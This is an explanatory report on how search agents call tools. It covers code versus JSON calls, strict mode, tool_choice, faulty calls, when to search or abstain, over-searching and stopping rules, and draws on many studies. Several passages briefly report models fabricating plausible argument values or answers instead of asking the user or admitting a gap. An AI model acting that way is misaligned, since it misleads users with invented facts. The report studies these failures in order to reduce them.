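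Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways. The average across all the models was still slightly higher with JSON, at 78.6% compared with 77.0%, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini each lost between 20 and 27 points with code.

Where a script needed a line break, those three models all wrote a backslash followed by the letter n, so every script longer than one line failed. The prompt had specifically told them to use real line breaks. Patel and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the models sent each script as an argument of an ordinary tool call, and inside a JSON string `\n` is the correct way to write a line break, so they may have escaped it once too often. Without these three models, the averages are 78.0% for JSON and 82.3%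 for code.

Code had a clearer advantage when a question needed dozens of independent calls, because a short loop can replace a long list of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call on questions that needed up to 70. Its score with JSON fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, but stayed at 100% with code. GPT-5.6 Sol still made every required JSON call at 100. Code used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls and fewer above that. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

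Patel and colleagues also used 31 questions to test how a long tool list affects each format. When the list grew from only the relevant functions to 128 functions, the average for JSON fell by 2.3 points and the average for code rose by 5.5. They present this as a strength of code, but JSON still scored higher with the long list, 81.3% to 78.1%.

The results for chains of calls are the hardest to apply to search. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. With code, the model could calculate 2π × 7 itself and write both calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5's score on 52 such tasks rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with code. But the test functions only returned the arguments they received, so the models never had to use a real result. In the library question, the name Edith Marlowe can't be calculated, so a script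 would have to run the first search, extract the name from whatever text came back and put it into the second query before the model had read anything.

Code therefore makes sense for a search agent that has to look up the same fact for 50 countries, provided that the model writes working scripts. This comparison gives little reason to switch from JSON to code for two or three searches that each depend on the previous result.

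### How strict mode works

A harness can reject an invalid call only after the model has written it, but *strict mode* prevents the model from writing many invalid calls. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a model without strict mode might write the string "2" where the tool needs the number 2, or leave out a required argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers turn on strict mode by adding `strict: true` to a tool definition.

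A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally chooses the next token according to those probabilities. In strict mode, the software first rules out every token that would break a grammar built from the schema, then chooses among the rest. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this *grammar-constrained sampling*.

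Suppose a user asks for academic papers, but the `source` argument allows only "web" and "news". Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "scholar" a probability of 60%, "web" 30% and "news" 10%. Strict mode removes "scholar" and rescales the other two:

web: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

news: 0.10 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 25%

The call is now certain to be valid, but neither index is what the user asked for. Without strict mode, the harness would have rejected "scholar", and the developer would have learned from the error that a useful option was missing.

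The same limitation applies to every argument that accepts free text. "Edith Marlowe novelist died" is as valid a query under the schema as the correct one. Strict mode may also fail to enforce relations between arguments. A schema can require a start date and an end date, but the harness generally has to check separately that the start date comes before the end date.

In strict mode, OpenAI also requires developers to list every argument in the schema as required and to forbid extra ones. To keep `source` optional, the developer has to let it be null, meaning no value. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test called NoisyToolBench, in which models often made up plausible values for missing information instead of asking the user. If a schema requires an order number as text and doesn't allow null, strict mode forces the model to write some text there, even if the number appears nowhere in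 the conversation.

OpenAI's strict mode doesn't cover every call, so a harness still needs its own checks. Strict mode doesn't support every feature of JSON Schema. In the Responses API, if the developer leaves out the `strict` setting and the schema is incompatible, the API falls back to ordinary generation and reports `strict: false`. OpenAI also turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one message.

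### What goes wrong without strict mode

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, October 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions from HotpotQA and from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances. For each question, a model had to identify the entities involved, gather facts and give an answer, writing JSON that matched a different schema at each step. Only the prompt enforced these schemas. If the output failed a check, the model saw the error and got up to three more tries. The models weren't calling tools, so the closest parallel is an agent whose tool definitions are written in an ordinary prompt.

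Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. That average doesn't represent most of the models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 66.1% of its attempts and produced 878 of the failures. Without Haiku, the overall rate was 9.3%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The most common problem, with 681 failures, was a markdown code fence around the output, although the prompt asked for JSON only. Another 263 outputs broke a length limit, and 126 contained text that didn't match a required pattern. In 38 cases, mostly from GPT-4o, the model returned the schema itself instead of filling it in. Verma's software classified only one failure as broken JSON.

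When Verma removed the fences and checked the outputs again, only 48.0% passed. Nearly all the others contained text that was too long. A harness that reads the text inside fences, like the one in *PDE-Agents*, would have accepted about half of these outputs, but the rest would still have had a second error.

Some of the failures were due as much to the schema as to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded one field's 250-character limit, but never went beyond 315. When Verma raised this and two other limits and rechecked the same 178 outputs, failures fell from 28 to 10. In another case, an identifier had to start with a letter, but the entity's name was a street address, and a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`. Strict mode could have forced the identifier to start with a letter, but the task gave no rule for choosing one.

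### Making a call optional, compulsory or impossible

Strict mode controls the form of a tool call, and a separate setting, `tool_choice`, controls whether the model makes one.

| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call at least one tool | `required` | `any` |
| The model must call a particular tool | the function's name | `tool`, with its name |
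| The model can't call a tool | `none` | `none` |
| The model may use only some of its tools | `allowed_tools` | no such option |

For the library question, a developer could force a search in the first round to stop the model from guessing. The harness would then have to switch back to `auto`, because if it kept the setting at `required`, every reply would contain another call and the basic loop would never finish. When the agent has used up its searches, the harness can use `none` to get an answer.

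Changing the setting between rounds can raise costs. Anthropic's API has to process the conversation again when `tool_choice` changes, although the cached tool definitions and system prompt remain valid. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` lets a harness restrict the available tools without changing the list at the start of the prompt, so the cache still works.

Forced calls also conflict with thinking in reasoning models. To force a call, Anthropic's API writes the beginning of the model's reply, so the model goes straight into the call and skips the thinking it would normally do first. Anthropic therefore rejects `any` and `tool` whenever thinking is on. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 accepted forced calls, but Fable 5.1 returns an error. LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests to many providers, explains that thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and a forced call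 would skip it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists thinking as always on for the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 too, so the same restriction probably applies to them.

Anthropic suggests leaving the setting on `auto` instead and adding an instruction such as "Use the get_weather tool in your response." The model can then think before calling the tool, but it can also ignore the instruction. For models that accept forced calls, Anthropic recommends combining `any` with strict mode to guarantee that the model calls a tool and that the arguments fit the schema. For models that reject forced calls, the harness has to check whether the model searched.

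### Kinds of faulty call

Faulty calls differ in how easily the harness can catch them. The examples in this table use the `search` tool and the library question.

| Fault | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool name | `find_person`, which isn't on the list | The list of tools |
| Invented argument name | `keywords` instead of `query` | The schema |
| Missing argument | no `query` | The schema |
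| Wrong type | a list of words instead of text | The schema |
| Wrong value | "Edith Marlowe novelist died" | Usually nothing before the search runs |
| Input that doesn't exist yet | a search for the architect's death before the agent knows her name | A record of which results the agent has |

In *ToolScan*, an early study of how common these faults were, Kokane and colleagues tested 13 models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, travel and weather. They counted seven kinds of error: an invented tool name, an invented argument name, a wrong argument type, a wrong or missing argument value, an invalid format, too few calls, and needlessly repeated calls.

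Checking the calls against the schema would have caught some of these errors. One model wrote `releasestart` where the tool expected `startyear`, and another put `True` in quotation marks, which turned a true-or-false value into text. But the check would have missed GPT-3.5's request for jokes in the "workplace" category when a user asked for jokes about food, because the call was valid.

GPT-4 completed 73% of the requests, the best result, while Mixtral-8x7B completed 10%. On a scale where 1 means no errors of a given kind, GPT-4 scored 1.00 for format and 0.94 for tool names. Vicuna-13B, which its developers had tuned for conversation, scored only 0.50 for tool names and 0.40 for argument names. Across the models, the most common error was making too few calls, which checks on individual calls cannot detect. GPT models often answered the first part of a request and stopped, as GPT-4 did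 when it looked up a film's details but not where to stream it.

These models are now several generations old. By 2025, invented names and arguments had become rare in one test, *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025). It gave ten models 381 travel-planning requests, such as finding a restaurant that suited a user's preferences. Each tool needed data that an earlier tool had produced, and the prompt explained the correct order. The harness rejected any call whose inputs the model didn't have yet.

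Their counts for all ten models add up to 49 calls with a wrong tool name or wrong arguments, and 1,093 calls whose inputs didn't exist yet. In a typical case, a model searched for possible locations and then skipped to the second filtering step, which needed the output of the first. Three models made about 90% of these premature calls: Llama-3.1-8B with 347, GPT-4o with 318 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 314. GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none, so the best models of 2025 had largely overcome the problem on these five-step tasks. On tasks with eight steps, 1.8% of GPT-5's calls were invalid.

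Qian and colleagues attribute such errors to models losing track of what they have done and what data they have. In *CostBench*, the harness could spot every premature call because each tool accepted only a particular type of data, but a search tool accepts any text. If a model searches for the architect's date of death too early, using a guessed name, the harness will run the search, and the results may look reasonable while describing the wrong person.

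## Deciding whether to search at all

Before writing a query, a model with a search tool can choose to answer from what it learned in training, search, ask the user for more information, or abstain because the user's question has no definite answer as asked.

| Question | What matters | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| When did the architect of the Sydney Opera House die? | The fact is fixed and well known | Answer from memory |
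| Who runs the Sydney Opera House now? | The answer changes | Search |
| When did Marlowe die? | The name fits at least two people | Ask which one, or give both dates |
| Which architect will win the Pritzker Prize in 2040? | Nobody can know | Abstain |

Developers mostly rely on four tests: whether the fact changes, whether it is newer than the training data, whether the model is unsure, and whether anyone could answer the question. Rules about changing facts and recent events are easy to write, but the model needs to know today's date and when its training data ends to apply them. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) shows that Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 in its own apps contains both dates. Anthropic doesn't apply those prompts to its API, so a developer who uses the API should add the date.

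A rule for searching when uncertain is harder to write, because the model has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. Unanswerable questions are even harder to write a rule for, because an empty search result looks much the same whether the fact doesn't exist or the query was poor.

Earlier systems gave this decision its own component. Self-RAG, from 2023, trained a model to write special markers that triggered retrieval when it would help. Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, put a small classifier in front of the model to choose between no retrieval, one retrieval and several rounds for each question. Current products mostly leave the choice to the model and steer it with instructions.

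### Search instructions in commercial products

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the tool section of its prompt leaked. It included 6,471 tokens of search instructions, according to *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025). Claude was supposed to use its own knowledge for questions whose answers rarely change and search immediately for time-sensitive ones. In unclear cases, it was supposed to answer directly and offer to search.

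The number of tool calls depended on the question, and could be zero for a historical date or more than 5 for a complex request. Requests in a "research" category needed 2 to 20 calls: 2 to 4 for a simple comparison, 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources, and 10 or more for a report. If the user asked for a "deep dive", Claude had to make at least 5.

By April 2026 Anthropic had changed its approach to the unclear cases. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of leaked prompts, shows a new block named `search_first`. The block requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as a product's price or a country's leader, and adds that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." It also rules out the earlier practice of answering first and offering to check.

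OpenAI's prompts also seem to favor searching. *gpt 5*, a summary of a leaked prompt, lists many triggers for a search, including medical and legal questions, recommendations that could cost the user time or money, and any fact with more than a 10% chance of error. A copy of a later prompt, *gpt 5.4 thinking*, more bluntly requires a search if there is even a remote chance that a fact has changed since August 2025, when the model's training data ends.

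These are unofficial copies, and the current wording is harder to find. A June 2026 comparison, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains the `search_first` text, so at least one of those two models probably had it in its prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains only a version used in some chats with web search turned off. According to Fable 5.1's reply to a question from Willison, the search guidelines are in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says.

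Developers who use the API write their own instructions. Anthropic suggests "Use the tools to investigate before responding" to increase tool use a little, and "Always call a tool first before responding" to increase it more. To keep tool use low, it suggests telling the model to use its judgment. A forced call, described in the previous section, leaves the model no choice.

### When to ask the user

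Asking the user a clarifying question requires no tool call, but it takes the user's time. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 tells Claude to first try any tool that could resolve the ambiguity, such as search or a calendar, as Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Claude should ask at the outset only when it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user mentioned an attachment that isn't there.

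Searching before asking the user to clarify works well for "When did Marlowe die?" One search finds an architect and a novelist, and the agent can then give both dates or ask which one the user means. It works badly if the model guesses the missing detail instead. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet, asked "What's the weather?", might choose New York, while Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for the location.

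Searching also becomes less promising each time it fails. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the missing information is in the records at all, and *a* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

Suppose *p* is 80% and *a* is 50%. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the records contain the information drops from 80% to 67%, so the second search has a 33% chance. If searches keep failing, the third has a 25% chance and the fourth 17%. At some point asking the user becomes the better choice, and it does so sooner if searches are slow or the user is easy to reach.

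The formula assumes that the agent knows both probabilities, that each search has an independent chance of success, and that the agent can tell when a search has succeeded. These assumptions often don't hold for real agents. A query that failed once will probably fail again, and an agent can mistake a page about the wrong Edith Marlowe for the right one.

### What search does to unanswerable questions

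*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on abstention with a search tool. Its benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Xie and colleagues chose answerable questions similar in length and subject to the unanswerable ones, so that a model couldn't tell the two groups apart by how they looked.

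Nine models answered the questions with and without search. Each search returned three 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model could search up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. For unanswerable questions, it accepted an "I don't know", a request for clarification or a correction of the false assumption. Its judgments matched a human's on 84 of 100 such responses.

With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures.

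| Type of question | Questions | Unanswerable example | Abstention without search | Abstention with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 292 | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 384 | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 512 | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 27.7% | 22.0% |

In one case, the model Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that nobody had confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

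However, one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the average drop. Its abstention accuracy fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and search raised their scores on answerable questions by nearly 13 points. (The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, slightly below the paper's figure of 54.7%.) On questions whose answer nobody knows, these eight did equally well with and without search. Search therefore harmed abstention only slightly for most models. The bigger problem is that they abstained on only about half of the unanswerable questions either way, and on little more than a quarter of those with missing context.

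Whether a model correctly abstains seems to depend heavily on what the search returned. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort retrieved passages into those that pointed to an answer and those that indicated there was none. The six models they checked abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time when every passage pointed to an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every passage indicated there was none. Passages indicating no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write about what they know. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since a question is probably easier to recognise as unanswerable when every passage retrieved for it indicates that it has no answer.

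### Tokens per correct answer

To compare accuracy with cost, Xie and colleagues define *tokens per correctness*, or tokens per correct answer. Each question has a cost:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

The measure is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. Suppose an agent generates 400 tokens per question, reads 3,200 and searches twice. If each token read counts as a quarter of a generated token and each search counts as 500, the cost per question is 400 + 800 + 1,000 = 2,200 tokens. If half of the agent's responses are correct, the cost is 4,400 tokens per correct response.

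The weight of 500 for a search looks far too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. The agent in the example would cost the equivalent of almost 17,900 tokens per question, or about 35,700 per correct answer. The published figures therefore understate the cost of frequent searching and are more useful for comparing setups than for estimating real costs.

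Even with the low weight, search doubled the average number of tokens per correct answer, from 382 to 765. Much of the searching was unnecessary. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question in their correct responses, but Xie and colleagues found, by cutting the searches off earlier and making the models answer, that 0.36 would have been enough.

More reasoning increased token use without improving the overall result. OpenAI's o4-mini used 517 tokens per correct answer at low effort and 1,492 at high effort. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while its abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of roughly seven questions. The deep research version of o4-mini had the best answer accuracy in its family but used about 38,900 tokens per correct answer.

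Extra searches showed a similar pattern. With o4-mini's own search tool, overall accuracy was 57.4% with no searches allowed, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. Allowing up to 19 gave 60.1% at nearly twice the cost of allowing three, which supports the search limits described in the next section.

Poor sources also led to more searching. Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a large collection of general web text that contained no Wikipedia articles. The six models then used an average of 2,607 tokens per correct answer, up from 733, although answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and abstention hardly changed. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the worst abstention, 46.5%.

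The last of these experiments, which tested only GPT-4o-mini, put up to eight other questions before the one being scored. The model became less likely to abstain on the final question if the earlier ones were all answerable, while its abstention stayed level or improved slightly if they were all unanswerable. Costs grew with conversation length in both cases. A long run of successful answers may therefore make an agent less careful with the next question.

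### Getting a model to abstain

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six of the models, with these average results:

| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning and five examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate check before answering | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
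| Extra documents in the search index | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The warning is a few sentences telling the model that the question may be unanswerable and that "I don't know" is then the right reply. Adding it raised abstention by ten points, lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points, and reduced the cost, so it is the obvious thing to try first.

Adding examples helped a little more, but they were of the same kinds as the test questions (the president in 2050, the capital of the moon, the weather in an unnamed place). Users will ask other kinds of unanswerable questions, so the gain may be smaller in practice. The ten extra documents for each question explained why information on the topic was missing. They had little effect, perhaps because the search engine ranked them below ordinary pages.

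Even with the best remedy, the models gave a definite answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. These results come from models such as GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Llama 3.3, which are well behind current ones. Newer models may abstain much more reliably, so the experiment would be worth repeating on any model a developer plans to use.

### The gap between knowing and calling

A model may also search when it could have answered without searching. Two studies from May 2026 examined whether this happens because the model fails to detect that a search is unnecessary, or because it detects this and searches anyway.

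*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 2,250 single-step tasks, from adding 20 and 20 to looking up invented events. All six open models tested, which had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which a model could solve without tools.

Instructions gave little control over how often the models called tools. Adding "only if necessary" to the prompt removed an average of 0.06 calls per task. Describing the tools as expensive removed 0.46, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points, and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks, where the models needed their tools. When asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but never produced a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

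Sun and colleagues then examined the models' *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool. The probes made this prediction before the model had written anything, and they scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

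One method starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average, but by almost ten points for Llama-3.1-8B.

The results on search questions are less consistent. With the probe, Qwen3-4B made 404 searches for 250 HotpotQA questions, down from 802 with an ordinary prompt, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches to 367 with no loss of accuracy, perhaps because the model searched once to satisfy the rule and then answered. On the Natural Questions dataset, the instruction "only if necessary" increased searches from 263 to 377. Developers can't assume that an instruction will make a small model search more or less often, as its wording suggests.

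In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) treated a tool as necessary for a given model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, four small Qwen and Llama models either called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

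On the factual questions, three of the four models skipped necessary searches more often than they made needless ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, skipped a necessary search on 17.9% of the questions and made a needless one on 13.2%. With a calculator, the same model made needless calls on 38.2% of problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%. Telling such a model to use tools less would help with arithmetic but probably harm its factual answers.

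Cheng and colleagues also trained probes, and in most of the errors they traced, the probe correctly indicated whether to make the call but the model did the opposite. When they used the probe to force or block the call, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions and from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic.

A probe shows only that the hidden states contain useful information, which doesn't prove that the models knew and didn't act, though both titles suggest it. Some of that information may simply be the length of the sum, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such surface cues. The weaker results on factual questions fit that explanation, because those questions rarely look as hard as they are. Training may also account for some needless searches. In *SAAS* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answers searched on every question that it could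 have answered from memory.

Developers who use a commercial API can't read hidden states, but they can ask the model whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could manage alone, and used the probability of a "no" to decide whether to call a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, this method reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Cheng and colleagues found a plain yes or no much less useful. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the 817 factual questions, and made no searches.

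## Stopping rules in the prompt and in the harness

After each search, an agent must choose whether to search again or answer. A developer can influence that choice without retraining the model. The prompt can include a *sufficiency test*, such as checking after each result whether the year of death is now known. It can also state a budget, such as four searches per question, or set a penalty for each search to discourage searches that are unlikely to help. Alternatively, the harness can enforce a limit by removing the search tool and asking for an answer.

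The first three are only text, so the model may ignore them. A harness limit is more reliable, but a simple count of searches doesn't show whether an agent is about to find the answer or has been making no progress.

### OpenAI's advice since GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its advice was mainly about preventing too much searching. Sample instructions for coding agents, in an unofficial copy of OpenAI's *GPT 5 prompting guide*, tell the model to stop gathering information once it can name the exact content to change, or once about 70% of the top results point to the same area. If the results conflict, the model may run one more batch of searches and must then start the task. For tighter control, OpenAI suggested a fixed number of tool calls. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* gives an example in which the model gets two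 calls and may proceed even if it is still uncertain.

An agent with a budget that small needs such an option. The library question takes two searches if both succeed. If the first fails, the agent can use the second to find the architect but has none left to find the year she died. Unless it is allowed to report what it found and what is missing, it may make up a year.

Prompts caused some of the extra searching. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that instructions like "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" can backfire because GPT-5 is already thorough by default. The developers of the code editor Cursor had this problem with prompts they had written for earlier models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 got better at choosing between its own knowledge and its tools after the developers cut back these instructions.

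OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from 2026, replaces the fixed number with what it calls a *retrieval budget*, a description of when the evidence is good enough. For ordinary questions, the model should start with one broad search and answer if the top results support the main point. It should search again only if one of these conditions holds:

- The top results don't answer the main question.
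- A required fact, date, name or source is missing.
- The user asked for a comparison or a complete list.
- The model has to read a particular document or record.
- The answer would otherwise contain an important claim without support.

A model shouldn't search again just to improve phrasing, add examples or cite minor details. A separate sample instruction tells the model to check after each result whether it can answer with useful evidence, and to answer if it can.

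These instructions work well for the library question. After the first search, the agent still lacks the date of death, so a second search is justified. After the second, the agent has the date and should answer.

These rules work less well when the search tool is broken. Useless results never answer the main question, so the first condition on the list still holds after ten failed searches. OpenAI's outline for a complete prompt has a place for rules on when to retry, abstain or stop, but the developer has to write them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has a template that covers this case for tool calls run from code, with a stopping condition, a maximum number of retries, and an instruction to return a clear failure if a required result is still missing.

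Newer guides focus more on models that stop too early. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to pause and ask the user a question, and its sample prompts tell the model to persist until the task is complete. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives similar advice and has no retrieval budget. A developer who copies the persistence prompt into a search agent should add a condition for giving up, since the agent may never complete the task if the fact it is searching for isn't online.

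A model still needs a stopping rule when it reasons more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that high reasoning effort can lead to unnecessary searching if the stopping criteria are weak. This agrees with the o4-mini results in the previous section. However, OpenAI's guides give no measurements of how well the retrieval budget works.

### Breaking the search tool on purpose

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when their search tool no longer returns anything useful. The agents answered HotpotQA questions using ReAct's three actions (search, lookup and finish). Each question had its own ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts.

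An agent could take eight actions, including the final answer. If it used them all without answering, the question counted as wrong. The basic prompt did not mention the limit or this penalty. An answer counted as correct if its F1 score was at least 0.6, which is more lenient than exact match.

When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. The agent therefore received normal text with no error message, only about the wrong subject. Zhang and colleagues ran every question under six patterns:

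| Pattern | Results that fail |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Persistent failure | All |
| Recovery after one | The first |
| Recovery after two | The first two |
| Recovery after three | The first three |
| Late failure | The third and all later ones |

The main score is the average share of correct answers across all six patterns. An agent will do badly on the three recovery patterns if it gives up after one bad result, but retrying forever will get it nothing from a source that stays broken.

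Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgments of the results separately from their actions. At each step, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The question and reply stayed out of the original conversation, so neither could affect the agent's next action. For agents running without help, the researchers usually collected these judgments afterwards by replaying the recorded trajectories.

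Every agent whose judgments were recorded called 97% to 100% of a failing source's results useless. When they first retrieved a paragraph with a needed fact, most of the agents called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After calling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. On the other questions, they nearly always searched until they ran out of actions.

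Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 questions. When the harness made it answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of them (40%). In one trajectory, it called every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that a person named Barlow was in a band. It kept searching and never answered, but gave the correct answer when the harness stopped the search.

Optimism about the next search can't fully explain why the agents kept going. Zhang and colleagues asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing, but Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering.

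Stopping would have helped these three models slightly. If they had answered after five useless results, they would have been right 15% to 17% of the time. Instead, they continued, made about 2.5 more calls per question, and were right 1% to 7% of the time.

### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent's score doesn't show why the agent stopped. Suppose one agent answers after five useless results and another always answers at its sixth action. If the source is broken from the start, both answer at their sixth action.

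To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues compared different histories at the same step. In one history, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the other, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The measure, called Δ, is the difference in how often the agent answers:

Δ = P(answer, all results useless) − P(answer, latest useless but an earlier one useful)

Take an agent that has received five results. The table shows what three simple policies would do next.

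| Policy | Five useless results | One useless, one useful, three useless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after five useless results in a row | Answers | Searches | 1 |
| Always answer at action 6 | Answers | Answers | 0 |
| Answer at the deadline, action 8 | Searches | Searches | 0 |

A positive Δ means the agent stops because useless results have piled up. Δ is zero if the agent stops by the clock or at a deadline. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which can be sensible but doesn't help it leave a broken source.

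The published values combine decisions after three, four, five and six results, so even a perfect rule of five scores well below 1 (0.38 in a simulation). Without help, all four open models scored slightly below zero.

### What changing the prompt did

Zhang and colleagues then tried different additions to the prompt, along with a rule that the harness enforced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 300 questions, averaged over the six patterns, with Δ in brackets.

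| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 (−0.16) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (+0.01) |
| Stated budget | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Rule in words | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
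| Budget and price per search | 32.6 (−0.18) | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (+0.09) |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not tested |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

When one sentence in the prompt allowed Qwen3-8B to give a best guess from memory if the search results didn't help, the model stopped searching too readily. Its accuracy rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when the source was permanently broken, but fell from 50.0% to 36.7% on questions where the source recovered after three failures. It answered 55% of those questions before seeing any real results.

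With **the stated budget**, the model was told that it had eight actions and that running out counted as a wrong answer, and the harness showed how many actions remained. Accuracy rose for all four models, but on a broken source the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last possible action. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most because its main problem was answering too early, and the stated budget apparently led it to use more actions.

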